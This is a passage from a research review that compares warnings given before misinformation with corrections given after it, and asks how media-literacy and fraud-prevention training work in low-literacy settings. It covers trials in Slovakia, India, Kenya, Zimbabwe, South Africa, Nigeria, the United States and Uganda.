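Timing seems to matter little when people get the same message and are tested immediately. When they are tested later, a correction after the falsehood works better than a warning before it, at least when the message is about a specific claim they have to remember. Debunking's small advantage in the European experiment may have nothing to do with timing, since only the debunk mentioned the claim that people then had to judge.

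For scams, it matters a great deal whether a message addresses the exact claim or a general technique. Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues separated the two in another Slovak experiment, *Logika, fakty či odmeny* ("Logic, facts or rewards"). They asked people to rate 12 geopolitical and 12 financial claims, half of them true, and to rate them again two weeks later. Before or after the first rating, they gave most participants three tips for judging claims, illustrated by refuting some of the false claims and confirming some of the true ones. The main analysis covers just over 3,000 people.

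For claims the tips used as examples, correct answers rose by 9 points when the tips came after the first rating and by 7 when they came before. For claims the tips had not mentioned, timing made no difference, but the kind of tip did. Advice about reasoning, such as asking whether someone profits from spreading a claim, raised correct answers on these claims by 4 points, while advice about facts, such as checking the source and what the authorities say, raised them by 2. Tay and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on Instagram posts, where prebunking worked only if it explained the flaws in the argument.

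Of these experiments, this one comes closest to fraud because it included financial claims. The tips raised correct answers by 5 points on new financial claims but had no effect on new geopolitical ones. Priesol and colleagues suggest that lessons transfer more easily where people's group identity is not at stake. That is mildly encouraging, since a fake bank is unlikely to involve group identity. But the false claims came from alternative news sites, not investment offers, and nobody tried to persuade the participants to do anything.

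One-to-one impersonation is always a new claim in this sense, so the relevant results are those for new claims, where timing made no difference and the gains were small. The larger gains on refuted claims apply mainly to broadcast impersonation.

Experiments also differ in whether they measure belief or behaviour. Tay and colleagues asked people to imagine they had $4.99 to bid on each of five fair-trade products. An article that openly called fair trade a rip-off lowered the bids by 0.37 standard deviations. A rebuttal before or after the article did not reliably restore them, although both had worked well on the questionnaire. The later rebuttal appeared to do better, but the test was inconclusive. The results for belief and behaviour differed even though the stakes were imaginary and everything happened within about eleven minutes.

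Porter, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs*, found something similar in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. Fact-checks reduced belief in pro-Kremlin claims without changing which side people supported. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2025) argues more generally that researchers focus on whether people find misinformation accurate and neglect attitudes and behaviour. This is a serious gap for scams, because someone can half doubt a caller and still pay in case the emergency is real.

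### Does inoculation improve judgement or only increase suspicion?

Both approaches risk making people overcautious. In the Slovak experiments behind *Timing Matters*, the debunk also lowered trust in true claims, while the prebunk did not. *What Really Works Against Disinformation*, a summary of the research from Prague University of Economics and Business, describes this as greater overall caution and reports no backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens belief in the falsehood. The European experiment had no true articles, so it could not show whether either message made people overcautious.

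The dispute over inoculation games is older and sharper. It began when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about Covid-19. When the studies had used comparable true and false news items, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, only more likely to answer "false" to any item. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that a second study collected its own data the following year and reached the same conclusion.

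Their criticism depends on signal detection theory, which separates two things that a test score mixes together: discernment and how readily people answer "fake" when unsure. The simple score used earlier for the trader Grace separates the two only roughly.

Suppose a very trusting man rejects 16% of scams and 2% of genuine messages, which gives him a score of 14 points. After a lesson he rejects 69% of scams and 31% of genuine messages, and his score rises to 38. Under the theory's standard model, his ability is the same in both cases, and his score rose only because he became quicker to say "fake". His first score was low because he hardly ever rejected anything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided this problem by comparing the share of fakes caught with the share of genuine items wrongly rejected across every level of suspicion.

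Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis using the same theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. Simchon's co-authors include van der Linden and Lewandowsky, two leading inoculation researchers, and Stafford describes the 33 experiments as the proponents' own. The choice of experiments could have affected the result.

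*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* analysed individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, and its findings support the critics of prebunking. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Only paying people for correct answers improved their judgement without making them more suspicious. Priesol and colleagues also found that such payments helped, by 2 to 3 points, whereas a fixed fee did not.

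The two meta-analyses are similar in size and method but contradict each other, so the question remains open. The result on payments may be more useful for scams, since it suggests that people have some ability they don't use until they have a reason to. Scam targets have a strong reason to be careful but usually don't know that there is anything to judge, which is another reason to call back after any request for money. Judging by the summaries of the two analyses, none of the experiments tested this on fraud.

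### The Instagram field study

People on social media can swipe past material that laboratory participants would read, which is why the British Instagram trial by van der Linden and colleagues attracted attention. They served their video on emotional manipulation to 375,597 users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, they put a one-question quiz in the feeds of a comparison group and of users who had watched at least half the video. The viewers did 21 percentage points better, with a plausible range of 15 to 28.

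This result is based on 806 people who answered the quiz, 403 in each group. Only 45,285 users, about 12% of those reached, had watched enough of the video to qualify, and fewer than 1% of them answered. Instagram's advertising tools did not allow proper random assignment. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than people who don't, so some of the 21-point difference may have existed before the video. Only 38% of the comparison group answered correctly, which is odd because guessing between the two options would give 50%. Perhaps the headline didn't look manipulative to them.

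After five months the researchers surveyed people again and found a gap of 22 points among 676 responses. The respondents were probably different people from the first survey, and far fewer answered in the group that had seen the video, so those who replied may have been the most motivated. Even so, five months is much longer than the two weeks in which the Slovak prebunk's effect disappeared. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that a lesson about a single technique is easier to remember than one about several. The video also taught a technique, whereas the Slovak text listed facts about particular claims.

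The video cost $8.25 per thousand showings, which puts the whole campaign at roughly $7,300. The trial had no group that received a correction afterwards, so it can show that a prebunk is cheap to distribute but not that it works better than a debunk.

### When the harm is a payment

Almost all of these experiments measure what people believe after the intervention, which suits rumours better than scams. In Brashier's experiment, people who saw the tags afterwards made their first judgement without help. If the headlines had been requests for money, those who believed them would already have paid, and their better memory a week later would have helped only if a similar request came again.

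How much debunking's advantage in memory matters depends on how often people meet the same scam. As a rough illustration, suppose the gains Priesol and colleagues found on claims they had refuted, 7 points for prebunking and 9 for debunking, were reductions in the share of people who pay at each encounter. After one encounter, prebunking would prevent 7 payments per hundred people and debunking none, because the correction comes after the first payment. After two, the totals would be 14 and 9. Debunking would pull ahead only at the fifth encounter, by 36 to 35. This assumes that the prebunk can describe the scam exactly, that neither lesson fades and that gains on a quiz carry over to payments, and all three are doubtful. Still, debunking's advantage in memory has to be large, or the scam has to recur often, to make up for missing the first payment.

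The comparison could come out differently for a correction that arrives after the scammer's contact but before the payment. None of the experiments reviewed here had such an interval, because they used headlines, which involve no payment or other action that a correction could prevent. Participants also only read a text and filled in a scale, so the experiments can't show whether a lesson would still work against a scammer who responds to hesitation with a new excuse, more pressure or a supposed police officer on the phone.

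The participants were also used to reading and to answering questions online. Tay and colleagues recruited only people who had completed at least 5,000 paid online tasks, and 55% of Carey and colleagues' Brazilian sample had at least some college education. Trials in India and Africa, including a Kenyan test of scam tips, studied people more like those this question is about, but they rarely compare warning people beforehand with correcting them afterwards. The results of Brashier's experiment might carry over to people with less schooling, since neither analytic thinking nor political knowledge changed how well the tags worked, but all of its participants could read the tags.

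## Do warnings and corrections work where media literacy is low?

Trials in Africa, South Asia and Latin America don't always reach people with little schooling or online experience. Many researchers recruit through Facebook advertisements or survey companies, so their participants tend to be young, urban and educated. All of the trials below tested false news, rumours or manipulative posts, so applying their results to scams or cloned voices is an extrapolation.

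### A four-month course in Bihar

The best evidence that preparation can work where media literacy is low comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, enrolled about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Only 11.5% owned a phone, and 19% used the internet. Pupils in about half the villages took a course on misinformation. The rest took a course in conversational English, so that both groups spent the same time with a teacher and classmates.

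The course consisted of four 90-minute sessions, two to three weeks apart, in community libraries after school. The first explained what misinformation is and how it can lead to illness and violence. The second covered bias in the media and in pupils' own thinking. The third taught pupils how to judge a source and decide whether to pass something on. The fourth was about relatives who spread rumours. One pupil played a parent repeating a falsehood at dinner, and another, as the child, had to respond. Teachers also set homework, including family discussions, and handed out summary sheets.

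All the examples were about health, and the course was partly debunking because many pupils already believed health myths. In the English group, 55% thought exorcism could cure snake bites.

In the weeks after the last session, pupils judged eight health claims, half of them true. Those who had taken the misinformation course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones. Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved a pupil at the 50th percentile to the 61st. Belief in all four false claims fell, most for the claim that cow urine cures Covid-19 and least for the claim that mobile phone towers cause cancer. Teachers had discussed only two of the eight claims in class, and the result held without those two. Yet the pupils did no better than the English group on questions about the concepts they had been taught, such as confirmation bias, so they had apparently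 learned to judge claims without retaining the vocabulary.

About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 pupils. The gain on health claims was still 0.26 standard deviations, and the gain on political stories from the 2024 election, a subject the course had avoided, was 0.31. The Slovak tips described earlier, which people read once, did not help with new geopolitical claims, so a longer course may carry over to new topics better than brief tips do. The researchers also questioned one parent or guardian of each pupil. None of these adults had attended the course, but they showed a gain of 0.27 on health claims.

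The result for parents is the most relevant to people with little schooling, because the typical mother had at most five years of it. It is also the most surprising, since parents gained as much as their children. The homework and handouts may explain this, but a parent could also have overheard the child's answers or talked about the survey beforehand. Amar and colleagues found no robust effect on parents beyond health claims.

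The pupils had little experience of the internet but more schooling than many of their neighbours. They were in grades 8 to 12, in a state where 42% of children drop out before grade 10, and their families had expressed interest in a free government course. The quality of the teaching may also have differed. A media literacy organisation chose the misinformation teachers, who included journalists and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants, while a local consultant hired the English teachers. Amar and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain some of the effect.

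Just after the course, the pupils also believed true claims slightly less than the English group did, but the difference had disappeared four months later. Amar and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off in India, where well-known news channels have broadcast doctored footage. Their argument is weaker for scams, where even temporary overcaution could do harm.

The full cost was about $4.84 per pupil, or under $1 if existing schoolteachers taught the course and one-time start-up costs were left out. The Instagram campaign described earlier could show its video almost 600 times for $4.84.

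### Single lessons, games and videos

Earlier attempts in India were much shorter. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, ran an experiment with 1,224 people around India's 2019 election. Some received an hour of in-person training on two tools for checking stories. On average, the training did not make them better at identifying misinformation, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side.

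Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people in India a few tips for spotting false stories. According to Amar and colleagues, the tips improved discernment by 0.11 standard deviations among urban, English-speaking internet users but had no effect on people who received them offline, face to face. The two groups differed in schooling, language and medium, so we can't tell which of these mattered. In *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*, Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023) adapted an inoculation game for offline use and also found no measurable effect.

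Amar and colleagues state that every earlier media literacy trial in the Global South produced null results, but they also cite the 0.11 gain in India and gains of 0.12 to 0.15 from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire. A fairer summary for India is that short lessons have had small effects on people who already use the internet and no detectable effect on people who don't.

Researchers dispute the gains even among educated internet users. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023), in *Inoculation against conspiracy theories*, repeated the Bad News experiment in India and found that players got better at detecting misinformation, though the players were highly educated English speakers. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game helps people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. Two of these three researchers had made the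 same criticism of the earlier Western studies.

*Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* describes five humorous videos starring a well-known Indian influencer, each about one manipulation technique. One covered spoofing, or posing as a trusted source, which impersonation scammers also do. The researchers ran an online pilot, two field studies and a YouTube study with 129,710 people. The videos did not consistently improve viewers' ability to recognise the techniques. Viewers found them highly entertaining, so boredom is unlikely to explain the mixed results.

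Saleh and colleagues (2023) tested inoculation against extremist persuasion in Iraq. Extremist recruitment resembles a scam more than a false headline does, because a recruiter, like a scammer, wants the target to do something. In *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver cite Saleh's work as an example of psychology's contribution to countering extremism, but add that researchers still poorly understand what makes such programmes succeed outside the laboratory. This admission carries some weight because it comes from proponents of inoculation.

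A short course by text message did better in Kenya. *Inoculation against misinformation* (Athey, 2022) describes a preregistered study in which participants received one message a day for five days, each under 1,200 characters. The "Emotions" course taught people to stop and think when a post made them feel afraid, angry or superior. Another taught the tactics of misinformation, such as misleading graphs and imposter websites, and a third combined the two.

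In a study of about 9,000 Kenyans, the courses reduced people's intentions to share misinformation by 28% on average compared with no course, and 88% of that effect remained about two months later. The Emotions course worked best overall and did no worse than the others on posts that used faulty reasoning.

However, these Kenyans were not a sample with low media literacy. Athey planned to recruit English speakers through Facebook advertisements that offered free airtime, and expected them to be younger and more educated than the population. The main outcome was also what people said they would share. Sharing matters mainly for broadcast impersonation scams, where people forward a fake advertisement to their friends.

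### Corrections in Africa, Latin America and India

The standard evidence that corrections work beyond the West comes from Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*. They ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, using fact-checks from organisations that work in each country, such as Africa Check in Nigeria and South Africa. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. The effects varied little between countries, and most were still detectable more than two weeks later. Participants had to read a fact-check and complete a questionnaire, which would exclude many people with the least schooling.

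Brief corrections from ordinary users do much less. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and Britain nine Facebook posts about Covid-19. Some participants saw a comment under four of the false posts saying that the claim was wrong, with or without a link to a news organisation's fact-check. The comments reduced belief in the false posts by 5% to 11% in India and by 6% to 7% in Brazil, but the effect was statistically significant only in India, and only for comments with a link. The comments did not make people better at judging uncorrected posts. Participants came from online panels, the typical Indian or Brazilian participant had about two years of education after school, and the Indian posts were in English.

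*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) tested several approaches on more than 15,000 Facebook Messenger users. Warning flags and suggested related articles did not change what people intended to share. Asking people to consider whether a post was accurate reduced the sharing of false posts by about 2 percentage points. The researchers mention digital literacy as one possible reason results vary between places.

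A trusted organisation had more success in Zimbabwe. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, worked with Kubatana, a civil society group with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers, during the first Covid-19 lockdown. Kubatana sent a message about how the virus spreads in the first week and one refuting a fake cure in the second, both in English, Shona and Ndebele. A random half of its subscriber lists received each message on Monday and the rest on Saturday, so a Thursday survey could compare people who had seen it with people who had not. Those who had seen it got about 7 percentage points more answers right.

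The researchers also measured whether people were obeying the lockdown, which few would admit to breaking. They gave some people a list of four harmless activities and others the same list plus visiting friends or family, and asked only how many they had done. If the second group's average was 0.37 higher, about 37% of people had made such visits, though the answers didn't reveal who. The estimate was 37% among people who had not yet received the message and 7% among those who had.

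It is hard to believe that one WhatsApp message caused a fall as large as 30 points. Only 868 people replied to the two surveys, under 2% of those asked, and the list method gives imprecise estimates in small samples. The subscribers had also chosen to receive messages from a human rights group, as Bowles and colleagues point out. Still, this is one of the few trials in which a message seems to have changed people's behaviour as well as their beliefs.

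In South Africa, Africa Check and a team of researchers tested the effects of sending people corrections over six months. They enrolled 8,947 WhatsApp users and sent most of them three fact-checks every two weeks, either as single sentences with links or as a podcast. Each month, they quizzed most recipients on the fact-checks and the others on popular culture, paying more for correct answers.

Among recipients quizzed on the fact-checks, the chance of correctly answering a question about a recent fact-check rose from 40% to 50%. Their discernment on new stories improved by only 0.06 standard deviations, because they doubted false stories more without doubting true ones more. Their scepticism about conspiracy theories that Africa Check had not covered rose by 0.11 standard deviations. Recipients quizzed on popular culture hardly improved. Repeated debunking can therefore act as weak prebunking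 if people have a reason to pay attention.

### What separates success from failure

| Trial | Who took part | What they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amar and colleagues, India | Village pupils in grades 8 to 12, few of them online | Six hours of lessons over about four months | Clear gain that lasted four months |
| Badrinathan, India | People trained in person | One hour of training | No average gain |
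| Athey, Kenya | English-speaking Facebook users | Five text messages | Less intention to share false posts |
| Africa Check, South Africa | Mostly urban WhatsApp users, 89% with secondary education | Fact-checks for six months | Small gain on new stories |
| Bowles and colleagues, Zimbabwe | Subscribers to a civil society newsletter | One message a week | More knowledge, probably safer behaviour |
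| Altay and colleagues, India and Brazil | Online panels, typically with some college | Short comments under posts | Small gains, often uncertain |

Only the two Indian field experiments at the top of the table, and the offline versions of the tips and the game, tried to reach people with little schooling or internet access. Three of these four failed, and the one that succeeded gave people six times as much contact as the hour-long training. In a rough comparison, Amar and colleagues found that pupils needed at least two sessions to show any gain, and three to gain on most outcomes. They warn that pupils who kept coming may have differed from those who stopped.

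Contact time does not fully explain these results, since the Kenyan messages took a few minutes to read and the South African trial lasted six months. Amar and colleagues cite the South African trial as support for sustained teaching, but its gain on new stories was about a fifth of the gain in their own study. Perhaps people need some practice with a medium before a short lesson in it can help them, which would fit most of these results. The Kenyans already used Facebook and read English, so a few messages could build on those skills. A villager who has never checked a story online has to learn the purpose and the method together. But familiarity with the medium is not enough, since YouTube viewers did not improve consistently after watching the Indian videos either.

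Attention also matters, and these studies used inducements to get it. The Kenyan course offered airtime, the South African researchers paid for quiz answers, and the Bihar government offered a certificate and sent women from its rural livelihoods programme to remind families about classes. Even so, only just over half of the Bihar pupils attended all four sessions. A public campaign without these inducements would probably have smaller effects.

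The successful trials in Bihar and Zimbabwe both used trusted messengers, which most researchers think help. But neither trial tested the same lesson from a less trusted source, so trust may have mattered little. In the Altay experiment, adding a link to a fact-check from an established news organisation did not reliably make a comment more persuasive.

The case for local languages has the same gap. Kubatana's three languages surely helped people who read little English, but nobody compared them with an English-only version. Only the South African trial compared text with audio. The single sentences worked at least as well as the podcasts, and only a podcast with more sympathetic wording matched them on discernment. Most participants in that trial had been to secondary school, so the result does not apply to people who cannot read. None of these trials delivered lessons by IVR.

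The interviews in Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025), *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, help explain why lessons designed for newspaper readers may not work for people with little literacy. The 41 adults interviewed were mostly low-paid factory and domestic workers who described themselves as having little literacy. They were often suspicious and knew that videos can be edited, but many judged content by whether it looked or sounded right. One said that "if it looks real, then it probably is". When unsure, they asked an elder, an educated relative or a religious leader. A third of participants said that people should ideally check with a national news channel, but few did, and one estimated that checking would take 15 to 20 minutes.

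Advice to "check the source" therefore means something different to them, because if a cousin forwards a message, they consider the cousin the source. Some also said constant deception had worn them out and made it hard to believe anything, so a campaign that only adds alarm could make them worse off.

Yet the same networks could spread a warning further than any campaign. Participants felt a moral duty to pass on news of dangers, including financial scams, and several regretted sharing something that proved false. Sohail and colleagues used these findings to design an app, but they tested it with only 15 people and measured its ease of use, not its effect on judgement.

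### What carries over to scams

Party loyalty is probably why an hour's training made some of Badrinathan's participants worse at judging stories. Such loyalty does not always interfere, as Amar and colleagues found no consistent difference by party in the Bihar course. Scams seldom involve party loyalty, and lessons about them also give people a personal reason to listen. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, an experiment with Chinese university students, found that corrections worked through people's sense that a falsehood could harm them directly. That risk is easier to convey about fraud than about most rumours.

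Other parts of the evidence apply less well to scams. A reader can doubt a headline in private, but doubting a caller may mean refusing someone who sounds like a frightened son or hanging up on a supposed police officer. The Bihar course improved boys' and girls' private judgement equally, but girls did not become more willing to act against misinformation, for example by volunteering to dispel rumours in their community, and pupils in general still hesitated to correct a friend. Amar and colleagues attribute this to norms about gender and confrontation. A young woman who can recognise a scam may still find it hard to refuse an older man who claims to be an official, so scam lessons in such places may need to include practice in refusing, which none of these trials tested.

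One of the Pakistani interviewees explained that if a trusted friend sends something, you act on it. This rule fails against an impersonator, as does the Sudanese commenters' habit of judging a recording by its sender. A campaign that teaches people to trust messages from a particular charity or ministry also shows criminals whom to copy. A warning delivered in person, or on a number people already have, is safer than a WhatsApp message that people are expected to trust because of its logo.

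After six months, participants in the South African study knew more about how to verify a story but did not report doing it more often. People may be more willing to check a request for money than a rumour, particularly if the lesson gives them the number to ring. Checking a news story takes time and rarely benefits the person who does it, whereas ringing a relative back takes a minute and may save a month's wages.

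The Kenyan Emotions course is probably the closest of these lessons to scam training, because scammers also rely on fear to make people hurry. People can learn to stop when a message frightens them without knowing how fakes are made, and someone could teach this by radio. But this lesson covers only some scams. A fake investment advertisement appeals to greed, and a call from a supposed nephew may appeal mainly to duty, which feels like a reason to help rather than a warning sign.

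## Does training people in advance reduce what they lose to scams?

Banks, phone companies and regulators mostly prepare people for scams by giving them tips, such as never sharing a PIN. Some researchers have instead let people practise on simulated scams. Randomised trials have tested both methods, but of those described here, only one, in Uganda, measured whether people lost money. The others measured whether people could identify scams on a screen, or how interested they were in a fraudulent offer. None of the scams used cloned voices or faces.

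### Tips and caution in Kenya

In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) tested scam-spotting tips on 1,000 Kenyans in an online survey. They collected scam texts circulating in Kenya and genuine messages from banks and phone companies, then chose 12 from those their assistants had found hard to classify. Participants judged six messages, four of them scams. A randomly chosen half then spent about a minute on an animated graphic that warned about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for private information. Everyone then judged six more messages.

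In the second round, the tips made people more cautious but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. People without the tips caught 69% of the scams and accepted 71% of the genuine messages. People who had seen the tips caught 8 points more of the scams but accepted 9 points fewer of the genuine messages. Discernment, the score used earlier for the trader Grace, was 40 points without the tips and 39 with them. Sensitivity, the measure from signal detection theory, was also nearly the same, at about 1.05 and 1.04.

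Kubilay and colleagues' overall score, the share of all messages judged correctly, rose by 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Even that small rise depends on the mix of messages, because the test had twice as many scams as genuine messages, so people could score higher just by being more suspicious. If ten in every thousand messages were scams, as in the earlier example, the Kenyan figures would mean about 111 more genuine messages rejected for every extra scam caught. That probably overstates the damage, since the researchers deliberately chose confusing messages. On the easier ones, the tips helped people catch scams without making them reject more genuine messages.

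The researchers also paid half of the participants 10 shillings for each correct answer, but this did not improve their judgement. Payments had helped in some of the news experiments described earlier. Kubilay and colleagues suggest that people already try hard when the task is to spot fraud.

### Genuine messages that look like scams

Two of the four genuine messages in the Kenyan test contained one of the scam signs that the tips warned about. After reading the tips, people wrongly rejected these two more often, but did no worse on the other two. Kubilay and colleagues had found urgency, capital letters and shortened links in real texts from banks and from Safaricom, which runs the mobile money service M-PESA. They conclude that tips could be purely beneficial if banks and phone companies kept such signs out of their messages.

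This analysis rests on a handful of messages and doesn't explain everything. People given tips also became more likely to reject the one scam that had none of the signs, which may reflect general caution. Still, the remedy is inexpensive and doesn't require customers to learn anything. A bank that never sends links can tell its customers so, and the tip then works without exceptions.

Families can't tidy up their messages in the same way. Kubilay and colleagues left out texts from friends and relatives because the text alone couldn't show for certain whether they were genuine. A son who has really lost his phone will write or call from an unknown number, in a hurry, asking for money. A list of warning signs would flag both him and an impostor, whereas a verification routine might tell them apart. The Kenyan result is therefore a reason not to teach signs of fraud as a defense against one-to-one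 impersonation, though nobody tested this directly.

The tips improved judgement only among people with education beyond secondary school and among people who used five or more digital financial services. About 73% of the sample had that much education, so the average result comes from a group far more educated than most Kenyans. The tips also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

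### Longer lessons for Nigerian traders

A minute of training may be too short. In *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) gave some participants up to 25 minutes of training. They worked with Amana Market, a digital platform for agricultural trade, and invited 780 people from its network to a university laboratory in Zaria, in northern Nigeria. Participants averaged about 27 years old, around nine in ten had access to a smartphone, and more than half had been to college or university.

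The researchers divided them into four equal groups. The control group had no lesson. The second saw a short general warning that fraudsters might pose as businesses or agencies. The third heard and read seven signs of fraud, wrote them down from memory, and then listened again to fill in what they had missed. The fourth did the same but also had examples of each sign. Everyone then judged 20 invented messages, half of them fraudulent.

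No lesson made people more accurate. Compared with the control group, people given the fullest lesson caught about 3 percentage points more of the frauds, which could be chance, and accepted about 5 points fewer of the genuine messages, which is borderline significant. Byrne and colleagues note that people were more inclined towards suspicion the more intensive the lesson was, and that the sample was too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

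The lessons made participants more confident in their answers and raised their trust in digital financial services by 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also said they were more likely to use banks and mobile banking in future, by 10% and 7%. This could be a benefit in a country where the average adult made only 0.4 mobile payments a year, according to a 2019 World Bank figure quoted in IPA's *Evaluating Digital Fraud Prevention Methods for Small Businesses in Nigeria*. But Byrne and colleagues warn that people who feel safer without being any better at spotting fraud may give scammers more opportunities.

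Four weeks later, people who had taken the lessons still knew more about the signs of fraud. But even right after the lessons, they had not been able to apply that knowledge to realistic messages.

Byrne and colleagues also tried a verification code, which works rather like a family safe word between a company and its customers. At the end of the session, each person received or chose a five-digit code and learned that it would mark genuine messages. Three weeks later, the researchers texted everyone to ask for their month and year of birth, and included the code in only some of the texts. If people had been using the code to check messages, they should have replied less often when it was missing, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. This was a single text on a harmless-looking subject, but it illustrates that codes and safe words protect people only if they notice when one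 is missing.

Jang, King and Putman (2023) registered a larger field trial with 3,612 traders in *Reducing Non-Institutional Fraud and Building Trust in a Digital Market Platform*. They planned to include three phone lessons, each followed by two practice scenarios that a call-centre agent would explain, and to record whether traders complied with scammers and lost money. The registry entry, from August 2023, contains no results.

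### Fraud education in the United States

American evidence is more favourable to short lessons, at least for a while. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, studied 1,976 adults from a nationally representative panel. One group watched a three-minute video about five techniques used in investment fraud: promises of huge returns, claims of expertise, assurances that others have already joined, false scarcity, and gifts that create a sense of obligation. Another group read the same material, and a control group got nothing. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in three offers, two adapted from real frauds and one from a large brokerage firm.

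On a scale from 1 to 10, interest in the fraudulent offers averaged 5.4 in the control group, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Interest in the genuine offer fell much less, from 5.1 to 4.8 after the video and 4.5 after the text. People became somewhat warier of all the offers but especially of the fraudulent ones, so their discernment improved.

Six months later, the gain had disappeared among people who had seen only one lesson. They rated the fraudulent offers at 5.6 or 5.7, against 5.8 in the control group. The researchers had randomly chosen half of the taught participants to receive the lesson again after three months, in whichever form they had not already seen. These people rated their interest in the frauds at 5.2, a modest but reliable difference, and were no less interested in genuine investments than the control group. They still preferred the frauds, rating the genuine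 offers at 4.6 on average.

Burke and colleagues' most important finding for places with low media literacy is that nearly all of the reminder's effect was among people in the top two-thirds for financial literacy, and likewise for cognitive ability. Among people in the bottom third for cognitive ability, those who had only read the text rated their chance of losing money on the frauds, six months later, 5.9 percentage points lower than similar people with no lesson did. This is one of several subgroup results and may be a fluke, but it suggests that written warnings can fail the people who most need them, even when the writers aim for simple language.

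Burke and colleagues also describe an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), who phoned past fraud victims to warn them about particular telemarketing schemes. Two to four weeks later, these people resisted a sales pitch better, especially if it used the scheme they had been warned about. Similarly, in the laboratory studies of false claims, gains were largest for the exact claim a lesson had covered. Roy and colleagues cite two more studies, Robb and Wendel (2023) and DeLiema and colleagues (2024), in which inoculation improved scam detection without harming trust.

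All of these experiments tested what people said about invented or adapted offers. Nobody in Burke's experiment had any money at stake, and the researchers asked participants to assume they had money to invest.

### The story game in Uganda

The strongest evidence that preparation reduces losses comes from a trial with 27,162 Ugandan mobile money users. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) describes Beera Mubangule ("Be Ready"), a free game played through interactive voice response (IVR).

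Players follow Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business. Someone phones to ask for a PIN, an impostor claims to work for the mobile money provider, and a prize turns out to be too good to be true. Each time, players have limited time to choose a response by pressing a key, and then hear what happens next. The game took 18 minutes on average.

It teaches a three-step routine called stop, check, act. *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, compares the routine to crossing a street. People first stop by recognising the danger and getting away from the caller. They then check with a person or source they trust, and finally act, for example by reporting the number. The designers chose these steps after interviewing fraud victims, who described callers who created false urgency, gave them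 no time to think and kept them from consulting anyone. The routine therefore targets the interaction phase of a scam.

### How the Ugandan trial worked

The researchers recruited people who already used an audio information service run by Viamo, a social enterprise. They planned to sort participants into 24 blocks by language, sex and age, then randomly assign half of each block to the game, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their designs in advance. This makes young Luganda-speaking women, for example, equally common in both groups.

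People in the game group could choose the game from the service's opening menu or listen to something else. To encourage them to play, the researchers planned weekly texts and paid 1,000 Ugandan shillings, about $0.27, for each of the game's two levels. IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* reports that 10,656 people opted in, about 78% of those assigned to the game, and that 93% of those who opted in completed both levels.

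Besides the game, a random half of the game group received six audio messages, and about six weeks later everyone in the game group received seven texts summarising the lessons and urging them to act. Some people in the comparison group received two texts on how to check for SIM cards registered in their name and how to make a complaint.

IPA planned surveys one month and seven months after the game. Bird and Mazer write that the main results were measured six to nine months after it, but their 2026 conference abstract, *Building critical capabilities against digital deception*, gives nine months. The question about losses covered the previous six months.

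| What people reported | Comparison group | Game group |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Lost money to fraud (women only) | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Shared their phone, SIM or PIN details | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards in their name | 21.2% | 24.9% |
| Reported fraud attempts | 23.2% | 35.6% |
| Made a formal complaint of any type | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Saved through mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% |
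| Took mobile loans (women only) | 21.2% | 24.1% |

IPA describes all these differences as statistically significant. Of every 1,000 people offered training, 57 lost money, compared with 71 of every 1,000 who were not offered it, so the training prevented about one in five cases. Most of that reduction seems to have been among women. If half of the sample were women, the share of men losing money would have been about 5.9% without the training and 5.7% with it.

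### Two figures that need correcting

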